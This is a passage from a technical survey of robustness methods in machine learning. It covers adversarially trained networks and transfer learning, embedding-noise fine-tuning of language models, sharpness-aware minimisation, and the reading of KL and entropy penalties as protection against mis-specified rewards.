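| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 81.3 / 95.5 | 97.7 / 98.7 |
| Car models | 44.5 / 51.4 | 91.4 / 91.4 |
| Aircraft models | 38.5 / 44.2 | 86.2 / 86.3 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0 / 58.8 | 63.9 / 65.0 |
| Pet breeds | 91.9 / 92.1 | 94.4 / 94.4 |

The average gain across all 12 tasks was 5.2 points with fixed features but only 0.8 points with full-network training. The two CIFAR tasks accounted for more than half of the fixed-feature gain. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in photographs.

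Among six architectures trained for robustness at a radius of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10, and the relationship was stronger than among standard networks. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy each help transfer when the other stays fixed. Raising the radius increases robustness but lowers accuracy, so the best radius is a compromise. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. At such small radii a network loses little ImageNet accuracy, so better transfer does not generally require the large losses in the first table.

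Image resolution may explain the difference. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they lack fine detail even when enlarged to ImageNet size. A network that ignores small changes misses little in such images, but in sharper ones it may miss details that distinguish two aircraft. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 tasks to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the radius affected the other tasks almost exactly as it affected the CIFAR tasks. They treat this result as support for the explanation but not proof.

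In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied how the benefit depends on the amount of data for the new task. They fine-tuned four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three robust, on six datasets. They varied the number of training images, the number of layers retrained and the random seed, which gave 14,400 fine-tuned networks. The best robust network learned faster than the standard one and beat it on all six datasets, with the widest margin when the new task had few training images. The gains were largest for house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the datasets least like ImageNet.

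They suggest that robust networks rely more on shapes and less on textures. On a version of ImageNet that replaces the textures with those of paintings, the robust network classified 20.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 11.4 per cent for the standard one. After fine-tuning on such images, the figures were 64.2 and 36.1 per cent. But insensitivity to texture can't explain the whole benefit, because Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks transferred better than networks trained on the altered textures on every task they compared.

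An earlier study by Shafahi and co-authors found instead that a robust ImageNet network did worse than a standard one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues point out that the earlier network was trained against an adversary with a limit on the change to each pixel, while their best one was trained against an adversary with a limit on the Euclidean size of the whole change. The type of limit can't be the only reason, because Salman and colleagues also tested per-pixel limits of up to 8/255, and their robust networks beat the standard ones on both datasets. The benefit seems to depend on details of training and fine-tuning that these comparisons don't isolate.

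### Robustness or regularisation?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial training often helps transfer, but argue that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. In their simplest argument, which uses the manifold picture, they suppose that all images in both the old and the new task lie on a thin surface, and that the attacks move them off it. Robustness then depends on how the network behaves off the surface, and accuracy on both tasks depends on how it behaves on the surface, so either can change without the other.

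They propose that what matters is how much training restricts the features a network can learn. Let 𝓕 be the set of feature extractors, the layers below the last one, that a training method can produce. Let L_S and L_T be the losses on the source task (such as ImageNet) and the target task, and let g be a final layer fitted to a task. For the trained extractor f and its original final layer g₀,

$$\min_g L_T(g\circ f)-L_S(g_0\circ f)\;\le\;\max_{h\in\mathcal F}\Big|\min_g L_T(g\circ h)-\min_g L_S(g\circ h)\Big|.$$

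The proof first replaces L_S(g₀∘f) with its minimum over g. This can't decrease the left side, because refitting the final layer to the source task can't increase the source loss. Then, since f belongs to 𝓕, the resulting gap is no larger than the largest gap in 𝓕. A stronger regulariser makes 𝓕 smaller, which can lower this maximum but never raise it. On this account, adversarial training helps because it is one such regulariser.

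The inequality concerns the difference between target loss and source loss, which can shrink even when both losses rise. If regularisation raises the source loss from 0.1 to 0.4 and the target loss from 0.5 to 0.6, the difference halves from 0.4 to 0.2, but the network is worse at both tasks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that good performance on the target also requires a low source loss. Their bound therefore supports regularisation only as long as it does not raise the source loss too much.

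The experiments transferred ResNet-18 networks from CIFAR-10 to images of house numbers and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, retraining only the final layer, and measured robustness with a 20-step PGD attack. The main measure, relative transfer, was target accuracy minus source accuracy, compared with the same difference for a standard network. One experiment controlled the size of the final layer's weights during the original training. Larger weights improved relative transfer by allowing the features feeding into that layer to be smaller, but they also made the whole network more sensitive to attacks. Across these networks, the correlation between robustness and relative transfer was about −0.9.

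Stronger penalties on the slope or weights of the feature extractor also improved relative transfer, but they reduced robustness once they were large enough to damage source accuracy. Blurring ImageNet images, or shrinking and enlarging them, improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 but reduced robustness. This fits Salman and colleagues' explanation based on resolution, since blurred training images also discourage a network from relying on fine detail. Rotating or shifting the images, which doesn't meet the theory's conditions for acting as a regulariser, had no clear effect.

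There is strong evidence against the claim that robustness always improves transfer, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it. The evidence that regularisation fully explains the earlier results is weaker, because the experiments covered only two pairs of datasets and the main measure rewards a fall in source accuracy. In absolute terms, most of the regularisers could beat standard training, but they beat adversarial training only in some cases. It therefore makes sense to compare adversarial training with regularisers that need less compute before using it to improve transfer.

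### Noise and attacks on text

Text consists of separate words, so an adversary can't change it by a tiny amount. But language models first convert each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and training can perturb those numbers. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) does this by taking several steps towards a more damaging change in the embeddings. The calculation for each step also gives a change to the weights, and the method updates the weights once with the average of these changes.

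FreeLB raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa-large. These gains were on ordinary text. Training on perturbed embeddings doesn't guarantee protection against misspellings or synonyms, because a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real word.

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to token embeddings while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. For a text of L tokens (words or word fragments) with embeddings of dimension k, it adds a random number between −1 and 1, multiplied by α/√(Lk), to every coordinate. This scaling gives the noise a typical Euclidean norm of α/√3 (about 2.9 at α = 5), whatever the length of the text.

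After fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 29.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. Adding noise during fine-tuning raised the score to 64.7 per cent, and the gains on newer instruction datasets were about 8 to 10 points. Jain and colleagues found that the noise also made answers longer, which matters because judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The noise may have reduced overfitting to the style of the instruction data, but the results don't show that the model became more capable or better protected against hostile inputs.

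### Larger pretrained models

The transfer studies of 2020 used networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Many later vision models learn from much larger collections, some with billions of captioned images, and their features may leave less room for improvement. The small average gain that Salman and colleagues found with full-network training already suggests this.

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained without adversarial inputs. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) examines adversarial fine-tuning of such models, including vision transformers and models trained on captioned images. It identifies suboptimal transfer as a problem and proposes changing the perturbation radius on a schedule during fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning is therefore not a simple substitute for adversarial pretraining.

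The compute needed for adversarial pretraining would be easier to justify if many users could share one robust model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this can work in a simplified setting, where a transformer without the usual nonlinear parts learns to separate two categories of normally distributed points. After adversarial pretraining on many such tasks, the model adapts to a new one from ordinary examples in its input, without further training. As the relevant quantities grow, its accuracy under attack approaches the best possible. This result concerns robustness on new tasks, whereas the 2020 studies measured clean accuracy on new tasks. Evidence that adversarial pretraining improves that clean accuracy still comes mainly from ImageNet-trained ResNets.

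A drawback of sharing robust features between models is that attacks can transfer between them more easily. Attackers who can't inspect a target model often design an attack on a substitute and hope it also works on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared many vision models as substitutes and found that attacks designed on adversarially trained models were more likely to fool other models than attacks designed on standard ones. These attacks worked best when the target was adversarially trained too. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training leads different models to rely on the same meaningful features, so an attack on one model has to change those features, which makes it work on the others. Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen a similar pattern in 2017, when attacks designed on their gradient-penalised networks also fooled the other networks they tested.

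## Training for robustness to changes in a network's weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network against an adversary who changes its weights instead of its data. To first order, this penalises the length of the loss gradient. Attackers can rarely edit the weights of a deployed network, so most of the interest in SAM comes from its side benefits. Networks and agents trained this way often perform better with corrupted images, noisy actions or altered physics. Researchers usually credit these gains to flatter solutions, meaning weights around which the loss rises slowly, but the evidence for this is mixed.

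### From the worst nearby weights to a gradient penalty

Foret and co-authors introduced SAM in 2020. Its objective is the highest loss within a small Euclidean ball around the weights:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v\|\le r}\;L(w+v).$$

For a small change v, the loss rises by about v·∇L(w). The dual-norm identity then gives

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}L(w+v)\;\approx\;L(w)+r\,\|\nabla L(w)\|.$$

This link is approximate, because the gradient changes within the ball. For example, suppose a model with two weights, a and b, predicts abx and has a single training example with x = 1 and a target of 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = 2 and b = 1, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2), which has length 2.24. For r = 0.1, the penalised loss is 0.724, slightly below the true worst-case loss of 0.754.

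The approximation is least informative at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The penalty is then zero too, however sharply the loss curves upwards, while the true worst-case rise is about ½r² times the largest curvature. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, note that the practical version of SAM therefore doesn't explicitly minimise sharpness. It can still do so indirectly, because training on small batches keeps the weights moving around the bottom of a valley, where the gradient, and so the penalty, is larger if the curvature is larger. At a distance of 0.1 from the bottom, the gradient has length 0.2 if the curvature is 2 and length 10 if the curvature is 100.

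### Two gradients per step

SAM estimates the worst weights by moving a distance r along the gradient. It calculates a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+ru),\qquad u=\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|},$$

where η is the learning rate. In the example, the trial move goes from (2, 1) to about (2.04, 1.09), where the gradient is (1.34, 2.51). SAM returns to (2, 1) and takes its step with this gradient instead of (1, 2). Each step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation.

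One could also minimise L + λ‖∇L‖ directly. The gradient of the penalty is λHu, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a network with ten million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, but the calculation needs only the product Hu. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes along u, so a finite difference can estimate it:

$$Hu\approx\frac{\nabla L(w+hu)-\nabla L(w)}{h}.$$

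In the example, the exact product is (3.13, 4.92). A step of h = 0.1 gives (3.37, 5.10), and h = 0.01 gives (3.15, 4.94). Substituting the estimate into the gradient of the penalised loss leaves a weighted sum of two ordinary gradients:

$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{h}\Big)\nabla L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla L(w+hu).$$

Setting h = λ = r removes the first term and leaves the SAM update, so SAM is one finite-difference version of the gradient-norm penalty. With the general formula, a user can change the penalty strength without changing the length of the trial move. A later section covers the use of gradient penalties against reward hacking in language models.

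### Wrong labels, calibration and corrupted images

SAM is known for tolerating wrong labels in the training data, and Baek and co-authors examined why in a 2024 paper. Logistic regression shows one possible mechanism. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), so badly fitted examples contribute most. A correctly labelled example with a margin of 2 and a mislabelled one with a margin of −2 contribute 0.12 and 0.88, a ratio of 1 to 7.4. If an adversary changes the weights to lower each margin by 1, the contributions become 0.27 and 0.95, a ratio of 1 to 3.5. The mislabelled example therefore has less relative influence, whereas the reweighting adversaries discussed earlier would increase it. This calculation gives each example its own adversary, but SAM normally uses one weight change for a whole batch, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

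In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured several other benefits. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. For each seed, every method started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The table gives their results in per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Disagreement is the share of test images that two networks trained with different seeds classify differently.

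| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 72.0 | 58.6 | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 68.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 1.4 | 6.9 |

SAM raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.7 points without augmentation (rotating and cropping the training images) and by 2.6 points with it. Accuracy on clean images rose nearly as much, by 7.4 and 2.2 points, so the networks may simply have become better classifiers, with no special resistance to corruption. Better calibration is more clearly a separate benefit, because with augmentation the calibration error fell by four-fifths while accuracy improved only slightly.

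The same pattern appeared on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the networks started from pre-trained weights. Without augmentation, SAM lowered the calibration error from 25.7 to 22.3 per cent but did not significantly change accuracy on corrupted images. Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite work from 2023 that associates flatness with better transfer to new tasks.

### Flat rewards and changed environments

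In reinforcement learning, the weights determine a policy, so changing them changes the agent's actions. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) use this to argue that an agent whose reward is robust to changes in its weights is also robust to changes in its actions. They call a solution flat to radius r if no weight change of length up to r alters the expected total reward.

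Their proof assumes that in each state s the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ_w(s) and a fixed covariance. A weight change v shifts the mean by about Jv, where the Jacobian J contains the rates at which the mean action changes with each weight. Shifting the mean has the same effect as adding Jv to every action the agent would otherwise have taken. If the reward is flat to radius r, these action changes leave it unaltered too. Lee and Yoon conclude that the policy tolerates action changes up to a size Δ, where

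$$\Delta\le\|J\|\,r+O(r^2).$$

This inequality gives only an upper bound on Δ, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum tolerance. The argument also covers only the action changes that some change of weights can produce. Suppose a policy with one weight chooses the mean action ws, and the agent visits the states s = 1 and s = −1. Raising w by 0.1 changes the action by 0.1 in one state and by −0.1 in the other. A reward that is flat in w therefore doesn't show that the policy tolerates a steady wind that adds 0.1 in both states. The reward can also be flat because the weights have little effect on the actions. If J is 0.01, flatness to a radius of 1 covers action changes of only 0.01.

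Lee and Yoon offer what they call an informal link between flat solutions and robustness to changed dynamics and rewards. They expect a solution on a flat surface to lose less when rewards change, and a change in the dynamics also changes the rewards, because it leads the agent to different states. They don't prove this, so the case for robustness to new environments rests on their experiments.

Lee and Yoon added SAM to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In a simple navigation task, PPO took the shortest route through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while PPO with SAM kept a safer distance from them. The main tests used three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. Lee and Yoon trained each method five times and averaged 100 test runs. The table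 uses their scores to show the percentage of its original reward that each agent kept after a change, with PPO first and PPO with SAM second.

| Change | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the actions | 31 / 76 | 46 / 61 | 12 / 40 |
| Torso 20 per cent heavier | 80 / 95 | 48 / 100 | 16 / 102 |
| Ground friction 12 per cent lower | 101 / 100 | 51 / 78 | 95 / 101 |
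| Random noise in the training rewards | 77 / 92 | 93 / 96 | 46 / 83 |

SAM also raised the reward in the unchanged environment, for example from 4,758 to 6,523 on HalfCheetah in the action-noise comparison. The percentages adjust for this advantage, and agents trained with SAM still kept a larger share of their reward in all but one case.

The action noise was random, which makes it milder than the adversary in the theory. The reward test is milder still, because noise with a mean of zero leaves the average reward for every action correct. An agent can therefore do well in this test and still fail when its reward function favours the wrong behaviour. The changes in mass and friction are the best evidence of robustness to a new environment, because the agents had trained only under the original physics.

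Lee and Yoon also compared SAM with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains an opponent to disturb the robot. With the heavier torso, RARL kept 92, 98 and 99 per cent of its reward on the three robots, close to the results with SAM. SAM did better in the action-noise test. However, RARL's score on the unchanged HalfCheetah was 4,996 in that test and about 6,560 in the tests of mass and friction, a difference large enough to make the ranking of the two methods uncertain.

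On Hopper, a radius of 0.01 gave the best results. Radii of 0.005 or less brought little benefit, and radii of 0.05 or more made training unstable.

### Caution about an uncertain policy

An agent can also do damage while still learning. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies the SAM objective to safe exploration, which means learning a task with as few accidents as possible. The agent receives rewards and incurs costs for events such as entering a hazardous area, and training maximises the reward minus a multiple of the cost.

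Sharpness-aware policy optimisation (SHAPO) measures the adversary's change by its effect on the policy. For a small weight change v, the average KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix. If g is the gradient of the agent's objective, the most harmful change with a divergence of at most δ is

$$v=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

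SHAPO calculates a new gradient at these worse weights and uses it to improve the original policy.

Mani and colleagues show that the same step follows from treating the weights as uncertain. Suppose n independent samples determine the weights, so that the plausible weights follow a normal distribution around the current ones with covariance F⁻¹/n. The expected return (reward minus weighted cost) is then uncertain too. Choose a low percentile α of it, such as the fifth. To first order, the most probable weights with a return that low are exactly the ones that SHAPO uses, provided that

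$$\delta=\frac{z_\alpha^2}{2n},$$

where z_α is the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. Each update therefore improves a pessimistic estimate of how well the current policy works.

The formula is hard to use for choosing δ, because an agent's successive experiences are correlated and nobody knows how many independent samples they amount to. Mani and colleagues most often chose δ = 0.0001. With 10,000 independent samples, that corresponds to the 8th percentile, which is reasonably cautious. If all 10 million steps of a training run counted as independent, it would correspond to a return about 45 standard deviations below the mean. Mani and colleagues therefore treat δ as a fixed setting and tune it like any other.

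A simple case shows how the pessimism affects learning. Suppose the policy draws a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent tries the rare action 3. If the result is worse than average by 10, an ordinary update pushes the mean away from that action with a force of 30, while SHAPO with δ = 0.005 pushes with a force of 39. If the result is better than average by 10, the ordinary update pulls the mean towards the action with a force of 30, and SHAPO pulls with a force of 23. SHAPO therefore reacts more strongly than an ordinary update to rare bad results and less strongly to rare good ones. The effect reverses for actions within one standard deviation of the mean. As in the example with wrong labels, the calculation gives the adversary a separate move for each observation, whereas the algorithm makes one move per batch.

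Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing methods for safe learning and tested the combinations with five seeds on two navigation tasks with hazards and on two simulated walking robots, Ant and Walker2d, for which every fall counted as a failure. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every task, and it made the least safe episodes less severe. Mani and colleagues tuned SHAPO's two settings but kept the existing methods at their published settings, which gives SHAPO some advantage. However, for one of the methods they also varied the initial penalty for unsafe behaviour, and SHAPO improved the trade-off between reward and safety at every value. On one of the navigation tasks, SHAPO increased training time only from 85 to 100 minutes, because simulation takes up most of the time.

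Two further experiments support the explanation based on an uncertain policy. Applying SAM only to the critic, the network that predicts future returns, didn't make exploration safer and sometimes increased the cost. Measuring the adversary's weight change by its effect on the policy worked better than measuring it by its Euclidean length.

When Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to PPO without any explicit costs, it improved results on Ant and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, but made little difference on HalfCheetah, which has no such failure. Pessimism about rare disasters should indeed matter less on HalfCheetah. But Lee and Yoon's agents gained the most reward in the unchanged environment on that robot, so such pessimism probably doesn't explain their results.

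### Does flatness explain the benefits?

In 2017, Dinh and co-authors raised the strongest theoretical objection, which is that one can change a network's sharpness without changing its predictions. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both predict x exactly and fit the training example perfectly. The largest curvature of the loss is 2 at the first point and 100 at the second. With r = 0.1, the worst nearby loss is 0.011 at the first point and 0.50 at the second. One can rescale a ReLU network in the same way by multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten.

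The first model is safer if its weights change by a fixed amount, as they might when rounded. But the two models respond identically to new, corrupted or adversarial inputs, so sharpness alone can't determine how well a network handles them. SHAPO largely avoids this objection, because KL divergence depends on what the policy does rather than on how the weights represent it.

Flatness could still matter in practice if training rarely produces such badly scaled networks. Zhou and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reach flatter solutions when training switches to SAM for only the last few epochs, or passes through the data. For one network on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM out of 200 were enough to match the test error of full SAM training and reduce the largest curvature to a similar level. Most of the benefit disappeared when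 they instead used SAM for the first 80 per cent of training and then switched to SGD. Developers can therefore avoid most of SAM's extra computation by using it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues report a similar result for adversarial training on inputs.

Their theory explains the late effect through stability. SGD can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp, because its noisy steps keep throwing the weights out. Let S be the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian and S₀ the largest value at which SGD can remain stable. For a simplified version of SAM that moves the weights by r times the gradient, the condition becomes

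$$S\Big(1+\frac{r^2}{\eta^2}\,\frac{S}{S_0}\Big)\le S_0.$$

If r equals the learning rate η, S can be at most 0.62 S₀. In experiments, SGD tends to end near its own limit, so switching to SAM makes that solution unstable. The weights quickly leave it and settle at a flatter point in the same valley. The proof assumes squared error and a network that can fit the training data perfectly. It explains why SAM finds flatter solutions, but not why those solutions should classify new images better.

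Mason-Williams and colleagues found that better networks were often sharper. They used two measures of sharpness that rescaling between layers doesn't affect, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness (which, despite its name, is higher for sharper solutions). For the networks in the earlier table, SAM raised the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.03 to 0.11 without augmentation and from 3.9 to 5.6 with it, and relative flatness also rose. Increasing SAM's radius from 0.05 to 0.25 made the networks much sharper and improved accuracy, calibration and agreement between seeds. At a radius of 0.5, the Fisher–Rao norm rose further, but accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. At the smallest radius, 0.0025, SAM gave networks that were flatter and slightly better than the unregularised ones. SAM also slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm on Tiny ImageNet without augmentation.

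These results contradict Zhou and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues measured the largest curvature and used standard data augmentation. Mason-Williams and colleagues also recorded the average change in loss under small changes to the weights, which is closer to the largest curvature. SAM reduced this average change from 0.19 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, even though the other two measures rose. Whether SAM flattens a solution can therefore depend on the definition of sharpness.

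A small experiment shows that sharp solutions are not always overfitted. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. They infer that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network has to learn, so a good solution to a harder task may have to be sharper.

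Confidence may be a simpler explanation for part of their results on images. With the logistic loss, the curvature with respect to the score is y(1 − y), the same factor that weakened the effect of input noise on confident predictions. It falls from 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.001 at 0.999. The unregularised networks classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with an average loss of about 0.0001, so they were extremely confident. That alone would make the loss surface look flat, and the same overconfidence would cause poor calibration. With augmentation and SAM, training accuracy was about 98 per cent, so more examples had appreciable curvature. The unregularised networks also reached only 72 per cent accuracy, which makes them a poor example of what flat solutions can achieve. A fairer test would compare networks with equal training loss and similar accuracy.

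Lee and Yoon's measurements raise a similar doubt about flat rewards. SAM reduced the largest curvature of the reward surface by 98 per cent on HalfCheetah but by only 38 per cent on Hopper. Yet with the heavier torso, the share of reward kept rose by 15 percentage points on HalfCheetah and by 52 on Hopper. The amount of flattening evidently didn't predict the gain in robustness, but this can't refute the explanation, because there were only three robots and their reward surfaces were very different.

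## Entropy and KL penalties as protection against wrong rewards

When training penalises an agent's policy for its KL divergence from a reference policy, the penalty equals the most expected reward that an adversary could remove by altering the reward function within a fixed set. This equality is exact if the dynamics stay the same, but if they change too, entropy and KL penalties give only bounds. Practitioners mostly add these penalties to keep an agent exploring or to stabilise training, so any protection against wrong rewards is a side benefit.

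### From a set of rewards to a penalty

Suppose the true reward for action a in state s is r(s, a) − u(s, a), where r is the nominal reward and u is a cut that the adversary chooses from a set 𝒰_s. A negative cut is an increase. The rewards don't affect which states a given policy visits, so the adversary does the most damage by maximising the expected cut in each state separately:

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal U_s}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)-u(s,a)\big]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)-\sigma_{\mathcal U_s}(\pi_s).$$

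The penalty is the support function of the set of cuts, evaluated at the policy. This is the first theorem of Derman and colleagues, apart from a change of sign. They conclude that planning with uncertain rewards and planning with a penalty both converge as fast as ordinary planning.

If the cuts in a state have a Euclidean length of at most ρ, the penalty is ρ‖π_s‖. With two actions, ‖π_s‖ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for an even split, so the penalty favours randomising. In a single state with two actions that have rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy at ρ = 2 takes the first action 69 per cent of the time, and the worst cuts lower both rewards to −0.82. At ρ = 1 or less, the best policy always takes the first action, because even the largest possible cut to its reward leaves it at least as high as the other's.

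If the adversary can cut each action's reward by up to a separate fixed limit, there is no reason to randomise. The worst expected cut is an average of these limits, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. This is linear in the policy, so some policy that always takes the same action is optimal. Randomising helps only if the adversary has to trade off cuts to different actions.

### The rewards behind a KL penalty

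Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from the penalty and work out the set. Let π₀ be the reference policy and let the temperature τ be the strength of the KL penalty. In each state, the adversary may choose any cuts that satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{u(s,a)/\tau}\le 1.$$

A short calculation shows that the penalty equals the worst expected cut. Leaving out the state for brevity,

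$$\sum_a\pi(a)u(a)=\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)e^{u(a)/\tau}}{\pi(a)}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\tau\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{u(a)/\tau}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the second follows from the limit on the cuts. The adversary reaches the bound with

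$$u(a)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

It therefore cuts the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference does, and raises the rewards of the others.

With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives them equal probability, the best penalised policy chooses each action in proportion to e^r, which gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The worst-case cuts to the rewards are ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 and ln(0.269/0.5) = −0.620. They lower the first reward from 1 to 0.620 and raise the second from 0 to 0.620, so the agent can't gain by switching actions. The penalised objective is also 0.620, which is the expected reward of 0.731 minus a KL divergence of 0.111.

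A policy that always takes the first action would also earn 0.620 under these altered rewards. But against that policy, the adversary could raise the second reward, which the policy never collects, and so lower the first almost to 1 − ln 2 = 0.307. The penalised policy guarantees 0.620, compared with only 0.307 for the deterministic one. If the original rewards were right, however, the penalised policy earns 0.731 instead of 1.

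The temperature determines how large the errors can be. No action's reward can fall by more than τ ln(1/π₀(a)), which is 0.69 in the example but would be 0.07 at τ = 0.1 and 6.9 at τ = 10. The limit is looser for actions that the reference rarely takes. At τ = 1, an action that the reference takes 1 per cent of the time can lose up to 4.6. (A later section covers KL penalties in language-model training.)

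### Paying for changes to the reward

A more general derivation covers penalties on the states an agent visits as well as on its actions. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, let the adversary choose any reward function r′ but charge it for departing from r. The price comes from the convex conjugate of the penalty Ω, defined as Ω*(y) = max_μ [μ·y − Ω(μ)], where μ gives the share of the agent's time spent on each combination of state and action. Their result is

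$$\max_{\mu}\big[\mu\cdot r-\tau\,\Omega(\mu)\big]=\min_{r'}\Big[\max_{\mu}\;\mu\cdot r'+\tau\,\Omega^*\Big(\frac{r-r'}{\tau}\Big)\Big],$$

where μ ranges over the distributions that some policy can produce. A support function is the special case in which changes within the set are free and all others are infinitely expensive. For a KL penalty, the price rises exponentially with the size of the cuts. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the price is zero at the worst cuts, which lets them replace it with a limit.

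Husain and colleagues also prove that the penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward even without the penalty. This property is weak on its own, because in the one-state example every policy is optimal when both rewards are 0.620. The penalised policy differs from the others in that the adversary can't lower its reward any further.

In tasks with several steps, the worst cuts level the long-term values of the actions, not their immediate rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and let V(s) be the penalised value of the state. The best policy is

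$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau},$$

so the worst cut, τ ln(π/π₀), is Q(s, a) − V(s). Subtracting it makes every action worth V(s). Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary cuts the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

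### When the set depends on the policy

The KL set above depends on the reference and the temperature, but not on the policy being trained. Every policy is therefore judged against the same possible rewards, and the penalised policy has the best worst case of any policy. Other descriptions of the same penalty lack this property, so they are weaker claims about robustness.

Derman and colleagues give each action its own interval of rewards, which depends on the policy. For a KL penalty at τ = 1, the reward for action a may be cut by at most ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). For the policy (0.731, 0.269), the first reward may fall by up to 0.380, but the second must rise by at least 0.620, so the set excludes the original rewards. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on the policy also makes the best policy random, since a deterministic policy would be optimal if the intervals were fixed. Their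 intervals lie inside the fixed set of Brekelmans and colleagues and contain the same worst case, so the objective is the same and the fixed set gives the stronger guarantee.

Earlier work on entropy had no reference policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, showed that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds the policy's entropy to the reward, optimally solves some control problems with variable rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved robustness over the reward functions that satisfy

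$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_a e^{u(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon,$$

written here for a finite number of actions. The average runs over the states that the policy visits, so a policy can change the rewards it is tested on by going elsewhere. Applying the limit in every state separately avoids this problem without changing the worst case.

Leaving out the reference also changes what the guarantee means. With A actions, entropy equals ln A minus the policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy. Adding entropy and subtracting this divergence therefore give the same best policy, but the entropy objective is higher by ln A. In the one-state example it is 1.313, which is higher than either action's reward. With ε = 0, the worst case raises both rewards to 1.313, so the policy is protected only against increases. Brekelmans and colleagues point out this flaw and recommend including the reference.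 Setting ε = ln 2 in the example has the same effect, lowering the guarantee to 0.620.

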